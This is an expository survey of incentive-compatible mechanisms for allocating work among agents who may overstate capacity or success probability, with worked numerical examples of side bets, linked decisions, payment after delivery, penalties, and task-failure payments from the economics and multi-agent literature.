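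One problem is the size of the bets. If the capacities match with probability q, deterring a gain of 24 requires that the farm win 24 × (1 − q)/(2q − 1) when the claims agree and lose 24 × q/(2q − 1) when they differ. These amounts are 108 and 132 when q is 0.55, and 588 and 612 when q is 0.51. In the second case, an honest farm would lose 612 almost half the time. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), the seller cannot capture the full surplus if the bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability, meaning a cap on what they can lose.

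The allocator also needs to know q. If it designs the bet for q = 0.8 but the true value is 0.7, a lying farm expects to lose only 20 on the bet. Overstating gains it 24, so it still expects to profit by 4. Weather records may give a good estimate of how often two wind farms match, but few allocators have comparable data for two suppliers.

Collusion is a more serious weakness, because the bet pays the farms for agreeing with each other. Two farms that both have a capacity of 50 and both claim 100 each earn 24 + 8 = 32 more than if they had told the truth. They can end up doing this without making a deal, because if one farm always claims 100, the other does best to claim 100 too, whatever its capacity. Universal overstatement is therefore an equilibrium, as is honesty. The allocator can't tell from a single day's reports that this has happened, though over a long period it would notice that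 nobody ever claims 50.

The farms also have to trust the allocator. If they send their reports privately, the allocator could falsely tell one farm that its neighbour had claimed 50 and collect the 32. In *Mechanism Design with Private Communication*, Dequiedt and Martimort (2007) consider only rules that the allocator cannot manipulate in this way. Under these rules, correlation still helps, but its value varies smoothly with its strength. With the unrestricted bets, the allocator can do as well at 0.51 as at 0.8, but the bets become useless at exactly 0.5.

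### When the allocator makes many decisions

An allocator that deals with the same agent repeatedly can give it a budget of claims. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, start from a vote between two options. Every voter would like to claim a strong preference, so asking how strongly they feel is useless. But if there are two votes and each voter may claim a strong preference in only one, the claim shows which vote they care about more.

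The same idea can limit overclaiming by a small radio cell that earns 10 for each user it serves and pays no fine for assigned users it fails to serve. Its capacity is 8 users on half the nights and 4 on the rest, and the allocator assigns it as many users as it claims it can serve. Without a budget on its claims, the cell claims 8 every night. Suppose the budget requires it to claim 8 on exactly 50 nights out of 100. If the cell moves one of these claims from a night when its capacity is 8 to a night when its capacity is 4, it loses 40 on the high-capacity night and gains nothing on the other. It therefore claims 8 on the nights when its capacity is 8, as far as the budget allows.

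Jackson and Sonnenschein prove this for a broad class of decisions, without payments. The allocator has to know how often each type occurs, and types must be independent across decisions and across agents. The rule the allocator is aiming for must also be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one agent better off on average without making another worse off. Efficiency ensures that an agent can't gain by swapping its reports between decisions.

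The budget forces some false reports, because chance rarely delivers exactly 50 good nights. In the example, the cell's number of good nights will typically differ from its budget by about 4 in 100 nights, or about 40 in 10,000, so the proportion of forced false reports falls from 4 percent to 0.4 percent. In general, this proportion shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) had to loosen one of the bounds in the original paper, but the proportion of false reports still goes to zero as K grows.

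The agents must also accept the arrangement as a whole. If an agent could opt out of individual decisions after seeing the outcome, it could lie selectively and withdraw wherever the lie turned out badly. A cell that is free to drop users has a similar option.

A budget on high claims works only if the agent already prefers to make them on good nights. If the cell earned 10 for every user assigned to it, served or not, it would earn the same if it moved a high claim from a good night to a bad one. The allocator would get the right number of high claims, but on arbitrary nights, and the basic limit would apply again.

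Shared weather causes a different problem. With three or more agents, Jackson and Sonnenschein guard against collusion by checking whether the agents' reports move together more than independent draws should, and they replace suspicious reports with random ones. Honest reports from cells that share the same sunshine would fail this check. Side bets depend on correlation between agents, so an allocator can't simply combine them with this version of the budget, which requires that there be none.

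Permanent differences between agents do the most damage. Suppose half the cells are in sunny places and have a capacity of 8 on 90 percent of nights, while the other half are in the shade and have that capacity on only 10 percent. The average across all cells is still 50 percent, so the allocator gives every cell a budget of 50 high claims in 100 nights. A sunny cell has to understate its capacity on about 40 nights, which leaves 160 user places empty. A shaded cell has to overstate its capacity on about 40 nights, which leaves 160 users without service. Extending the period to 10,000 nights doesn't help. Each cell's share of high-capacity nights gets closer to its own average of 90 or 10 percent, but the budget is still set at 50 percent, so 40 percent of the reports remain false.

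The more recent *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) similarly finds that a principal gains nothing from linking decisions if they know nothing about how the decisions' circumstances are related and want the best worst-case guarantee. It also describes a result by Ball and Kattwinkel, who bound the errors a budget causes when chance or a wrong estimate makes it inaccurate, and show that no other way of linking the decisions can offer a better guarantee.

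If the allocator let each cell choose between a budget of 90 high claims and one of 10, a shaded cell would take the 90, since surplus claims do it no harm and it may have more than ten good nights. The choice of budget is a report about capacity, and the cell makes it only once, so the allocator has no other such choices to link it to. A charge of 10 for each high claim would change this, because the extra users bring in 40 on a good night and nothing on a bad one. But with that charge, both kinds of cell would report honestly every night without a budget.

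## Paying suppliers for what they deliver

A supplier that can make 100 units and one that can make 125 may report the same capacity, but only the larger one can fill an order for 125. If the allocator pays after delivery for the units delivered, the smaller supplier profits less from the same claim. Payment based on reports alone would not create this difference.

### What a false claim earns

In the earlier example, the buyer needs 150 units. Supplier A can make 100 at a cost of 1 each, B can make 50 at 2, and C can make 130 at 3. Without A, B and C would make all 150 units at a total cost of 400.

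An honest A receives a VCG payment of 400 − 100 = 300, because B's 50 units cost 100. If A claims it can make 125 units, B's order shrinks to 25 units, which cost 50. A buyer who pays when it places the orders then gives A 400 − 50 = 350. A spends 100 on production either way, so its profit rises by 50. That 50 is what B saves by making 25 fewer units, which A doesn't make either.

B's payment falls from 150 to 75 and its profit from 50 to 25. The buyer spends 425 instead of 450 but gets 125 units instead of 150, so the price per delivered unit rises from 3 to 3.40.

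### Waiting for delivery

Dash and colleagues repair the payment in four steps:

1. Each supplier reports its set-up cost, its unit cost and its capacity.
2. The allocator finds the cheapest plan and places the orders, but pays nothing yet.
3. After production, it measures how much each supplier delivered.
4. For each supplier, it recomputes the cheapest plan with the delivered amount in place of the reported capacity, and makes the VCG payment for that plan. If the supplier delivered less than its order, the allocator also subtracts a fixed penalty δ.

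When A claims 125 and delivers 100, the recomputed plan has A making 100 units and B making 50. A receives 300 − δ and keeps 200 − δ, compared with 200 if it had been honest.

Dash and colleagues prove that for any δ above zero, reporting all three figures honestly is a dominant strategy, and that an honest supplier never loses money by taking part. A supplier can't gain by exaggerating its capacity, because the exaggeration changes nothing unless it leads to an order beyond the supplier's true capacity. In that case, the supplier earns at most what it would have earned by reporting the amount it delivered, minus δ.

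The theorem assumes that suppliers care only about their own profit and know their costs and capacity. If any one supplier is removed, the others must still be able to do the job. Otherwise, the cost of doing it without that supplier, which was 400 in the example, would be undefined. The allocator also has to find the exact cheapest plan. Dash and colleagues give a method that fills in a table with one entry for each combination of supplier and quantity, or 600 entries for three suppliers and 200 units. Nisan and Ronen, in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, prove for a related scheduling problem that their payment after delivery no longer makes truthful reporting the best strategy if the allocator uses an approximate plan.

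Finally, the allocator must detect every shortfall and be able to collect the penalty. Later work often assumes that it can. For example, *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025), which matches jobs to providers who report their own availability, assumes that the allocator detects every failure and charges a penalty larger than the payment for the job. Suppose a job pays 300, costs the provider 100 and carries a penalty of 310. A false claim loses the provider 110 if detection is certain, but gains 45 on average if the allocator detects only half the failures.

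### Set-up costs and sudden losses of payment

According to Dash and colleagues, a supplier that can't fill its order should still make all it can. This is true of A, which earns 2 on each unit it delivers, but not always of suppliers with set-up costs.

*Distributed Mechanisms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Dash, 2006) gives the figures for the earlier example of a buyer who wants 200 units. We call the suppliers X, Y and Z.

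| Supplier | Capacity | Set-up cost | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Y | 150 | 200 | 1 |
| Z | 175 | 120 | 2 |

The cheapest plan takes 50 units from X and 150 from Y, at a total cost of 525. Z can win the whole order by claiming a capacity of 200. It then delivers 175 units, but the recomputed plan doesn't use Z, so its payment is −δ. Dash puts Z's loss at δ, which leaves out the 470 Z spent on production.

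The same arithmetic can hit an honest supplier. Suppose Y reports its usual capacity of 150, and its machine breaks down during the job.

| Units Y delivers | Payment to Y | Y's cost | Y's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 395 | 350 | 45 |
| 100 | 320 − δ | 300 | 20 − δ |
| 99 | −δ | 299 | −299 − δ |

If Y makes 100 units, X can supply the other 100, and the recomputed plan still includes Y. If Y makes 99, the buyer would need a third supplier for the last unit, so the cheapest plan uses X and Z instead. Y then loses its entire payment for being one unit short, although the buyer keeps the 99 units Y made.

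Suppose Y has made 40 units when it learns that it can make at most 99. The remaining 59 would cost it 59 and earn it nothing, so it does best to stop, and the buyer has to find 59 more units elsewhere. A small δ does not prevent this, because the loss comes from the recomputation.

### Suppliers unsure of their capacity

Dash and colleagues call their mechanism "robust to uncertainties about the capacity of agents", but they prove only that a higher δ lowers the claim. This is weaker than their result for known capacities because it does not show that honestly reporting the median, or any other statistic, is the supplier's best choice.

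Suppose A can make 100 units on nine days out of ten and 60 on the tenth, and has to report before it knows which kind of day it will be. If it claims 60, it earns 120 every day. If it claims 100, it earns 200 on good days and 120 − δ on bad ones, an average of

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × (120 − δ) = 192 − 0.1δ.

It therefore claims 100 as long as δ is below 720. Dash and colleagues' printed formula for this threshold gives 1,000 because it omits the cost of the job on days when the supplier falls short. An allocator that relied on the formula and set δ at 900, hoping for a claim of 100, would get a claim of 60. C would then make 40 units at 3 each. On nine days out of ten, A could have made them at 1 each, so 80 would be wasted on each of those days.

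A fixed penalty punishes honest suppliers who are unlucky. With δ at 500, A's best claim is 100, which is also its true median. It earns 142 on average, so the participation constraint holds, but on a bad day it loses 380. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty applies whatever the cause of the shortfall, and see this as a way to make suppliers responsible for their forecasts. Prashanth and colleagues object that a penalty of 1,000 may be inappropriate for a supplier that could probably have made 125 units but ran into unforeseen trouble.

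A fixed penalty is also the same whether one unit is missing or 40. *Contract Design for Energy Demand Response* (2017) gives the example of two suppliers that promise to reduce electricity consumption. The first can deliver any amount between 100 and 200 with equal probability, and the second any amount between 50 and 250. If both promise 150, each falls short half the time, so a fixed penalty costs them the same on average. A charge of 1 per missing unit favors the more reliable supplier, costing the first 12.5 on average and the second 25.

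Dash and colleagues suggest adjusting δ for each supplier according to its record. This could spare a reliable supplier a heavy penalty for a rare breakdown. But a new supplier has no record, and an unlucky supplier's record may look just like that of one that exaggerates.

### A market without a central plan

Dash and colleagues also test a continuous double auction, in which no central allocator computes a plan. Each buyer posts a price and the exact quantity it wants, and each seller posts a price and the most it will supply. A trade happens as soon as the prices are compatible and the sellers can fill a buyer's entire order.

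In simulations, the market averaged 83 percent efficiency with 15 buyers and 15 sellers, and 86 percent with three of each, where 100 percent is the cheapest possible plan. When demand was low, efficiency fell to as little as 53 percent in the large market and 67 percent in the small one, because several sellers paid set-up costs for work that fewer sellers could have done.

The auction does not make capacity reports truthful. Dash and colleagues programmed the sellers to choose random prices above their costs but always to offer their true capacity, so the simulations could not show whether sellers would profit from lying. The trading rules also include no penalty for a shortfall, so a seller paid at the time of the trade can gain by selling units it can't make, unless something outside the market deters it.

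Dash and colleagues treat the 83 percent as a likely lower bound because they expect better-informed traders to do better than random ones. But better-informed traders might also discover that they can exaggerate their capacity, in which case some trades would fail and efficiency could drop.

### Suppliers that gain by displacing rivals

A fixed penalty can be too small for a hostile supplier. Prashanth and colleagues model hostility by adding 1 to the supplier's payoff for every unit in its order, whether or not it makes the unit. An honest A then has a payoff of

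300 − 100 + 100 = 300.

If A claims 125 under the rule of Dash and colleagues, its payoff is

300 − δ − 100 + 125 = 325 − δ.

The lie is profitable whenever the fixed penalty δ is below 25. Prashanth and colleagues replace δ with a variable penalty equal to the number of units by which the original order exceeded the order in the recomputed plan, which for A is 125 − 100 = 25. The table compares the rules, using δ = 10 for those with a fixed penalty.

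| Rule | Honest A | A claims 125 |
|---|---|---|
| VCG payment at assignment | 300 | 375 |
| Payment after delivery, fixed penalty | 300 | 315 |
| Payment after delivery, variable penalty | 300 | 300 |
| Payment after delivery, both penalties | 300 | 290 |

With the variable penalty alone, A is indifferent between honesty and lying. The theorem of Prashanth and colleagues still holds, because a dominant strategy only has to be at least as good as the alternatives. But even a small extra benefit from a large order, such as easier access to a loan, would make lying better for A. Adding a small fixed penalty, as in the last row, gives A a reason to be honest.

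The variable penalty is 25 because the model values each unit at 1. If A actually values each unit in its order at h, the lie changes its payoff by

25h − 25,

so A gains 50 if h is 3. Prashanth and colleagues allow for other values by putting the supplier's own reward function into the penalty, but then the allocator has to know that function. A supplier has no reason to reveal how much it would enjoy ruining a competitor. An allocator that can only put an upper limit on h could charge that much per displaced unit, at the price of heavier penalties for honest suppliers who have bad luck.

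Prashanth and colleagues also say their penalty leaves the other suppliers with no loss. In the example, B's profit falls by 25, the amount of the penalty, but the payment formula doesn't pass the money on to B.

A hostile supplier can also avoid the penalty by lying about its cost. In another example from Prashanth and colleagues, the buyer again needs 150 units. A supplier can make 125 at 3 each, and its rivals can make 50 at 2 and 100 at 4. If the supplier is honest, it makes 100 units and earns 400 − 300 = 100. If it reports a unit cost of 1, it gets an order for 125 and earns 450 − 375 = 75. It loses 25 in profit but takes 25 units from a rival, and it pays no penalty because it delivers the full order.

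Prashanth and colleagues calculate a payoff of 200 for honesty and 175 for the lie, but the second figure counts only the 100 units the supplier would have been assigned at its true cost. If we count the 125 units in its actual order, both payoffs are 200. With that same count, a supplier that values each unit at 2 instead of 1 gets 300 from honesty and 325 from the lie.

### When capacities change and payment comes later

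Prashanth and colleagues extend their rule to suppliers whose costs and capacities change over time, with each period's values depending only on those of the previous period. In every period, the suppliers report again and the allocator places new orders. When a job takes several periods, the allocator waits until it is finished, then uses the delivered amount to compute the supplier's contribution and the variable penalty, and adds interest for the delay.

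Their example uses nearly the same three suppliers, whose true types stay constant, and A exaggerates in a single period. A unit of money one period from now is worth 3/4 of a unit today. Without A, the others would spend 400 in every period, which is worth 400/(1 − 3/4) = 1,600 today. A's contribution in the period of the lie is

1,600 − (100 + 3/4 × 1,600) = 300.

The penalty is 25, as before. Prashanth and colleagues give A's payoff after the lie as

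300 − 25 − 100 + 125 = 250,

and compare it with 300 for honesty. The sum is actually 300, so the lie costs A nothing here either. Their theorem for the dynamic rule claims only ex post incentive compatibility, which allows such ties, so the corrected figure is consistent with it.

The interest is meant to make the supplier indifferent to when it finishes. If an honest A finishes one period late, it receives 300/(3/4) = 400, which is worth 300 today at the allocator's rate. But suppose A is more patient and values money one period from now at 0.9 of its value today. The late payment is worth 360 to A, so A gains by working slowly. The allocator can avoid this by setting a deadline after which no more interest accrues.

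### Who supplies the missing units

B makes 50 units in the recomputed plan, but it actually made 25, and the buyer is still 25 units short. With honest reports, the buyer pays A and B 450 in total. After A's lie, it pays them 375 − δ under the rule of Dash and colleagues. This leaves 75 + δ for the missing units, or 3 each plus a small amount from the penalty. If late units cost 10 each, the buyer pays 175 − δ more than with honest reports.

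Nisan and Ronen's scheduling mechanism, an early version of payment after delivery, avoids this problem by basing payment on the plan that the agents carried out. The allocator wants to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. It reimburses each agent for its actual working time and adds a bonus that falls by 1 for every unit of time until the last job is done. In their example, one agent needs 10, 30 and 45 units of time for three jobs, and another needs 100, 60 and 100. The best plan gives the second job to the slower agent and finishes at time 60. If the faster agent claims to need only 4 for the second job, it gets all three jobs and finishes at 85 instead of 60, so its bonus falls by 25, the length of the delay it caused.

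We can apply the same principle to A by using the actual cost of replacing its missing units. If these cost p each, the others' total cost is 50 + 25p, and A receives

400 − (50 + 25p) = 350 − 25p.

This is 300 if B still has its idle capacity and makes the units at 2 each, 275 if C makes them at 3, and 100 if late units cost 10. A now loses by lying whenever replacements cost more than 2, and the allocator doesn't have to choose a penalty in advance.

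The principle also makes Y's loss of payment less abrupt. If Y delivers 99 of its 150 units, X can make another 50 for 75, and Z can make the last one for 122. Y then receives 198 instead of nothing. Once Y has paid its set-up cost, each further unit costs it 1 and saves the buyer 2, so Y has a reason to keep working. Y still loses 101 in all because setting up Z for a single unit is expensive.

The weak point is the price of the replacements. C knows that the buyer is in a hurry and that A will bear the cost, so it may ask for far more than 3. The allocator could limit this by agreeing prices for late units before placing the first orders.

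*Mechanism Designs for Stochastic Resources for Renewable Energy Integration* (Tang and Jain, 2012) also considers an arrangement in which a power generator has to cover its own shortfall at the spot market price, which is the price of electricity for immediate delivery. Where no replacement is available, some buyers have to go without. In *A Two Stage Stochastic Mechanism for Selling Random Power* (Dahlin and Jain, 2018), electricity retailers are asked in advance what it would cost them to cover a shortfall. If too little renewable power arrives, the mechanism uses these figures to decide whose supply to cut and compensates the retailers affected.

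### When other suppliers depend on the missing work

B earned less because of A's lie but didn't lose money. An honest agent can lose money if its work is useless without someone else's. In *Creating incentives to prevent execution failures*, Zhang and de Weerdt describe a job that is worth 10 to the first agent once it is finished. The first step costs that agent 8, and completing the job costs a second agent 1. Under VCG payments, the first agent pays 1 and the second receives 2. If the second agent takes the money and does nothing, the first loses 9. Delaying the payments doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first agent might then leave without paying its share.

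Zhang and de Weerdt therefore collect a deposit from every agent before the work begins. An agent that causes a failure forfeits its deposit, and the others get theirs back plus enough compensation to cover any loss. This makes honesty an equilibrium: each agent does best to be honest if the others are. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if the allocator can verify everything the agents declared. Otherwise, an agent that expects another agent to fail may misstate its own costs or goals to steer the allocator towards the plan whose failure brings it the most compensation.

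The problem extends beyond this payment scheme. Zhang and de Weerdt, in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, find that when tasks depend on each other and agents may fail deliberately, no rule can always choose the best plan and also make honesty a dominant strategy, even if the allocator detects every deliberate failure. In practice, the allocator usually can't tell deliberate failures from accidents, and Zhang and de Weerdt leave open how to design a rule that handles both.

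### Signs that the rule is failing

Zhang and de Weerdt prove that under VCG payments, when the other agents are honest, overstating capacity raises an agent's profit only if the resulting plan can't be carried out. An allocator that measures deliveries can therefore expect profitable exaggeration to show up as a shortfall, but it still has to work out whether a shortfall came from a false claim or from bad luck.

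A buyer can learn more from several orders than from one. If A delivers exactly 100 units whether its order is for 110 or 125, its capacity is probably fixed at 100. A supplier with random capacity will deliver different amounts when it falls short. If a buyer asks such a supplier for its median capacity and orders the full amount it claims, the supplier should fall short about half the time, so a much higher rate suggests exaggeration.

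Rivals' order books can also show the problem. In the example, B has idle capacity for 25 units on the day the buyer is 25 units short. Other signs are a rising price per delivered unit, like the increase from 3 to 3.40, and growing spending on late replacements. If suppliers with high set-up costs tend to abandon jobs after a breakdown, the allocator should check whether the recomputed payment leaves them anything for continuing.

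If suppliers never fall short, the penalty may be too high. When A claims 60 units to stay safe, it always delivers in full, and the only visible sign is that C regularly gets orders at 3 per unit. The allocator can't observe the capacity A is holding back. *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* likewise assumes that understating, unlike overstating, cannot be detected. The allocator can test the penalty by lowering δ for a while. If claims rise a good deal and shortfalls only a little, the old penalty was keeping useful capacity out of the plan.

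An allocator can't use delivery records to detect a hostile supplier that wins orders by understating its cost, because the supplier fills every order. The allocator sees only a low reported cost and rivals with less work, which it would also see if the supplier had become more efficient. To distinguish the two cases, the allocator would need evidence of the supplier's actual costs.

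## Paying for tasks that may fail

For some tasks, such as delivering a parcel, the allocator sees only whether the agent succeeded or failed, so payment by units delivered doesn't suit them. An agent's capacity for such a task is its probability of success, and the agent overstates it by reporting a probability higher than the true one.

### A single task

Suppose a task is worth 100 to the allocator. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 and spends 30 on the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Agent B succeeds with probability 0.6 and spends 10. The expected surplus from using an agent is its probability of success times the value of the task, minus its cost. This is 60 for A and 50 for B, so A should get the task.

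A VCG payment calculated from reports would again reward overstating. B could claim to be certain of success, win the task and collect 100 − 60 = 40 for an attempt that costs it 10.

Porter and colleagues repair the payment by using the actual result in place of the reported probability. The allocator gives the task to the agent with the highest reported surplus. If V is the value of the task and S is the highest surplus among the other agents' reports, the winner receives

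V − S if it succeeds, and −S if it fails.

With honest reports, A wins, receives 50 on success and pays 50 on failure. Its expected profit is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 − 30 = 10.

If B claims a probability of 0.9, its reported surplus is 80 and it wins. It then receives 40 on success and pays 60 on failure, so it expects

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 − 10 = −10.

In general, a winner with true success probability p and true cost c expects a profit of p × V − c − S. Its report affects whether it wins but not this profit. An honest agent wins when its true surplus, p × V − c, is above S, which is exactly when it expects winning to be profitable. Reporting both cost and probability honestly is therefore a dominant strategy, and an honest agent never expects to lose money.

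In effect, the allocator sells the task. A pays 50 for the right to attempt it and collects 100 if the attempt succeeds. The allocator ends up with 50 either way, and A bears all the risk, gaining 20 on success and losing 80 on failure. A later section covers agents who cannot pay after a failure.

The allocator is also protected from agents' honest mistakes. If B wrongly believes that its chance of success is 0.9, it wins the task and loses 10 on average, while the allocator collects 60 for certain. The mistake reduces the total surplus from 60 to 50 but raises the allocator's share, so the allocator has no financial reason to correct it.

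### Why several tasks are harder

The allocator can apply this rule to each task separately if the tasks are independent and their values add up, but not if tasks are valuable only in combination.

Suppose two tasks are worth 3 together and nothing separately. Only one agent can do the first task, and only another agent can do the second. Both agents have no costs and never fail. Under the rule of Porter and colleagues, each agent receives 3, because the allocator would get nothing without that agent, so the allocator pays a total of 6 for work worth 3.

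Other rules have the same problem. If one agent's cost were 2, the work would still be worth doing, and the allocator would have to pay that agent at least 2. An agent with no cost can claim a cost of 2, so the allocator must also pay it at least 2 to keep it honest. The same holds for the other agent, so the allocator pays at least 4 in total. It therefore can't always choose the best plan, make honesty a dominant strategy, satisfy the participation constraint and avoid a loss all at once.

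Dominant strategies themselves can fail when one task needs another. In an example from Porter and colleagues, delivering an object is worth 20 and each attempt to carry it costs 1. Carrier E owns a direct route that works 10 percent of the time. E also owns the first leg of a longer route, and carrier F owns the second leg. Each leg works half the time. The longer route has an expected surplus of

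0.25 × 20 − 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5,

compared with 1 for the direct route. The last cost is only 0.5 because F makes no attempt if E fails.

The allocator pays F the surplus everyone else actually gets, minus the 1 they could have expected without F. F receives 18 if the object arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't. If E is honest, F expects a profit of 2.5.

Suppose that E's leg never works but E claims that it works half the time. The object never reaches F, and F pays 2 every time without attempting anything. F would do better to claim that its own leg never works, since the allocator would then choose the direct route and F would pay nothing. F's best report therefore depends on what E can really do.

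Porter and colleagues prove that when some tasks depend on others and some are valuable only in combination, no rule can always choose the best plan while also making honesty a dominant strategy and satisfying the participation constraint. This holds even if the allocator is willing to lose money.

To see why, suppose F could also do a different job alone. The allocator can't base its offer for each job on F's own report, or F would manipulate the offer. Say F earns 6 from the joint job if E does its part, loses 2 if E doesn't, and earns 2 from the solo job. F wants the joint job only if E is reliable, but the allocator knows only what E claims. If E falsely claims to be reliable, F gains by misstating its own costs to get the solo job.

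The allocator can still make honesty each agent's best choice in the weaker ex post sense, which assumes that the others are honest. Porter and colleagues prove that the payment used for F does this, satisfies the participation constraint, and leads to the best plan. But F loses money three times out of four when both carriers are honest, and the allocator may lose money too.

The allocator can reduce these losses if it can verify each agent's actual costs after the work. It then reimburses those costs and gives every agent a small share of the total surplus. In the example of A and B, a 10 percent share means that A receives 37 on success and 27 on failure, so it loses at most 3 instead of 80. B receives 6 on average for doing nothing, and the allocator keeps 48 of the expected surplus of 60.

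The smaller risk comes with a weaker incentive to be honest. If B claims 0.9 and takes the task, the total surplus falls from 60 to 50 and B's share falls from 6 to 5. B loses only 1 by lying, compared with 10 under the original rule, so a small side benefit from having the task would make lying worthwhile.

### Three approaches to dependent tasks

*Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2016) lets agents report their opinions of one another. *Reassignment-Based Strategy-Proof Mechanism for Interdependent Task Allocation* (Ghoneim and Rintanen) reassigns a failed task to another agent. *Efficient Teamwork* (Csóka) has agents report good and bad luck as it occurs.

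| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions (Zhao and colleagues) | The allocator sees which tasks succeed, and its formula turns honest opinions into true probabilities | Honesty is best if the others are honest | The agents, including those that only gave opinions |
| Reassignment (Ghoneim and Rintanen) | An agent either can or can't do a task, the allocator knows who failed, and agents have room for all the work they win | Honesty is a dominant strategy | An agent that fails gets no pay, and the allocator bears the delay |
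| Reports of luck (Csóka) | Agents know their own odds, are indifferent to risk and can pay, and their luck is independent | Honesty is an equilibrium, and honest agents never expect to lose | Each agent bears its own luck |

### Using other agents' opinions

An agent may misjudge its own chance of success, and a former customer may know something it doesn't. Suppose B puts its chance at 0.9, a former customer puts it at 0.3, and the truth is the average, 0.6. Both A and the customer put A's chance at 0.9. An allocator that averages the two opinions gives the task to A, but one that relied on B's own estimate would have chosen B.

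The customer also needs a reason to be honest, so Zhao and colleagues make everyone's payment depend on the result. The customer receives the surplus that the others actually get, minus the surplus they could have expected if the customer had given everyone the lowest rating. If the customer rated A and B at zero, both would average 0.45. Their expected surpluses would be 15 and 35, so the allocator deducts the larger, 35. The customer receives 70 − 35 = 35 if A succeeds and pays 30 + 35 = 65 if A fails.

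The customer expects to gain 25 but risks losing 65 on a task it has no part in. The allocator now expects to keep 25 instead of 50. It collects 115 from A and the customer if A fails, compared with the 15 it keeps if A succeeds, so it would have a motive to hinder A if it could.

Ramchurn and others showed that honesty is best in the ex post sense when the allocator uses a weighted average of opinions. Zhao and colleagues later state more generally that honesty is guaranteed to be best in this sense if and only if both the agents' valuations and the formula for combining opinions are multilinear. A formula is multilinear if its result changes at a constant rate as any one input changes and the others stay fixed. Weighted averages and products are multilinear, but maximums and square roots aren't.

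The example of a passenger who dislikes uncertainty shows why valuations must be multilinear. Suppose the passenger values a ride at 100p², where p is the driver's probability of completing it. If a driver has a probability of 0.5 and a cost of 30, the ride is worth only 25, so the allocator should not arrange it. But the allocator pays 100 for a completed ride and nothing for a failed one. The driver can get the job by claiming a probability of 0.6, which makes the ride look worth 36, and would then receive 50 on average.

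The condition on opinions may be stricter than necessary. Zhao and colleagues omit the proof, saying it follows from their results on valuations. Suppose B's true probability of success is the square root of the product of its own estimate and the customer's, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. This formula isn't multilinear. But if the allocator uses it and bases all payments on actual results, each agent's expected payoff still rises and falls with the true surplus, which is highest when all reports are honest.

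It matters more whether the formula is correct. If the allocator averages opinions when it should multiply them, it will choose the wrong plan even when the reports are honest.

The participation constraint holds as long as no agent without a task is harmed when others complete theirs. Zhao and colleagues illustrate such harm with a man who would be unhappy if two of his acquaintances shared a car, and who might receive no compensation. They find that if the allocator can't observe results at all, rules can be both truthful and efficient for at most a small part of the range of valuations.

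### Reassigning a failed task

Ghoneim and Rintanen study agents who know whether they can do a task and may claim tasks that they can't do. In their example, a company improves a piece of land in a fixed sequence of steps, each of which adds 10 to the price. Contractors G and H report these costs for the first five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
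| H | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Neither G nor H claims the sixth step, so the plan ends after the fifth. The cheapest plan gives steps 1 and 5 to G and steps 2, 3 and 4 to H. G's report is honest, but H claims steps 1 and 3, which it can't do.

Suppose the company pays for each completed step what the other contractor would have charged. G makes a profit of 2 on step 1. H then fails at step 3, so the work stops before G reaches step 5. If G had claimed a cost of 4 for step 3, it would have won that step, lost 1 on it, and then earned 4 on step 5, for a total profit of 5 instead of 2. Ghoneim and Rintanen prove that no rule with a single round of assignment can both choose the best plan and make honesty a dominant strategy in this setting.

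The proposed solution is to give a failed task to the agent with the next lowest reported cost and continue. An agent that fails at any task forfeits its entire pay. For each task they complete, the other agents receive the lowest cost reported by a rival that has not failed at that task, or the task's full value if there is no such rival. G now does steps 1, 3 and 5, receives 5 + 10 + 8 = 23 and spends 13, for a profit of 10. It no longer needs to lie to keep the project going.

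H has spent 4 on step 2 and will receive nothing. It has no reason to do step 4, so the company may have to give that step to G as well. The company also pays the full 10 for step 3 and gains nothing from it. The model leaves out the cost of delay, which could be large because an agent that can do none of the steps risks nothing by claiming it can do them all.

The rule works poorly when failures are random. An honest agent with a 90 percent chance of success would lose all its pay one time in ten. Ghoneim and Rintanen suggest letting such an agent try again, but the allocator would then have to distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that never could have succeeded.

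Limited capacity causes a further problem. Suppose two projects have two steps each, and each step is worth 10. Only G can do the first steps, at a cost of 4 in project one and 2 in project two, but it has time for only one of them. Only H can do the second steps, at a cost of 1 in project one and 7 in project two, and it also has time for only one.

Project one has a surplus of 15 and project two a surplus of 11. With no rivals, each agent receives the full value of its step. G therefore earns 6 from project one and 8 from project two, so it will hide its ability to work on project one. To prevent this, the allocator would have to pay G at least 12 for project one and H another 10, a total of at least 22 for work worth 20. Ghoneim and Rintanen prove that with such limits on capacity, no rule that makes honesty best, even only in the ex post sense, can protect the allocator from losses.

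### Reporting luck as it occurs

Csóka considers teams whose members observe their own progress and can adjust their work to one another's. Each agent first describes the ways its work could go, with their costs and probabilities. It then reports each chance event as it happens, and the allocator updates the plan.

In Csóka's example, a project is worth 20 if both of its tasks succeed and nothing otherwise. M can do the first task for 5. N can do it for 6, but can wait before starting and spend nothing if the allocator cancels. P and Q each have an even chance of completing the second task. P spends 1 if it fails and 3 if it succeeds, while Q spends 2 if it fails and 4 if it succeeds. Q is more expensive but learns its result before N has to start, and P learns its result only after that.

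M and P have the lowest costs and an expected surplus of 3. N and Q have an expected surplus of 4, because N starts only if Q succeeds.

The allocator chooses N and Q, and each agent's payment has three parts. The allocator reimburses the agent's reported cost. It also pays a bonus equal to the amount by which the agent's offer raised the surplus of the best available team, which is 4 − 3 = 1 for both N and Q. When the agent reports a chance event, the allocator pays it the resulting change in the project's expected surplus, or collects the amount if the change is negative. Q therefore receives 6 if it succeeds, because the expected surplus rises from 4 to 10, and pays 6 if it fails, because the expected surplus falls from 4 to −2.

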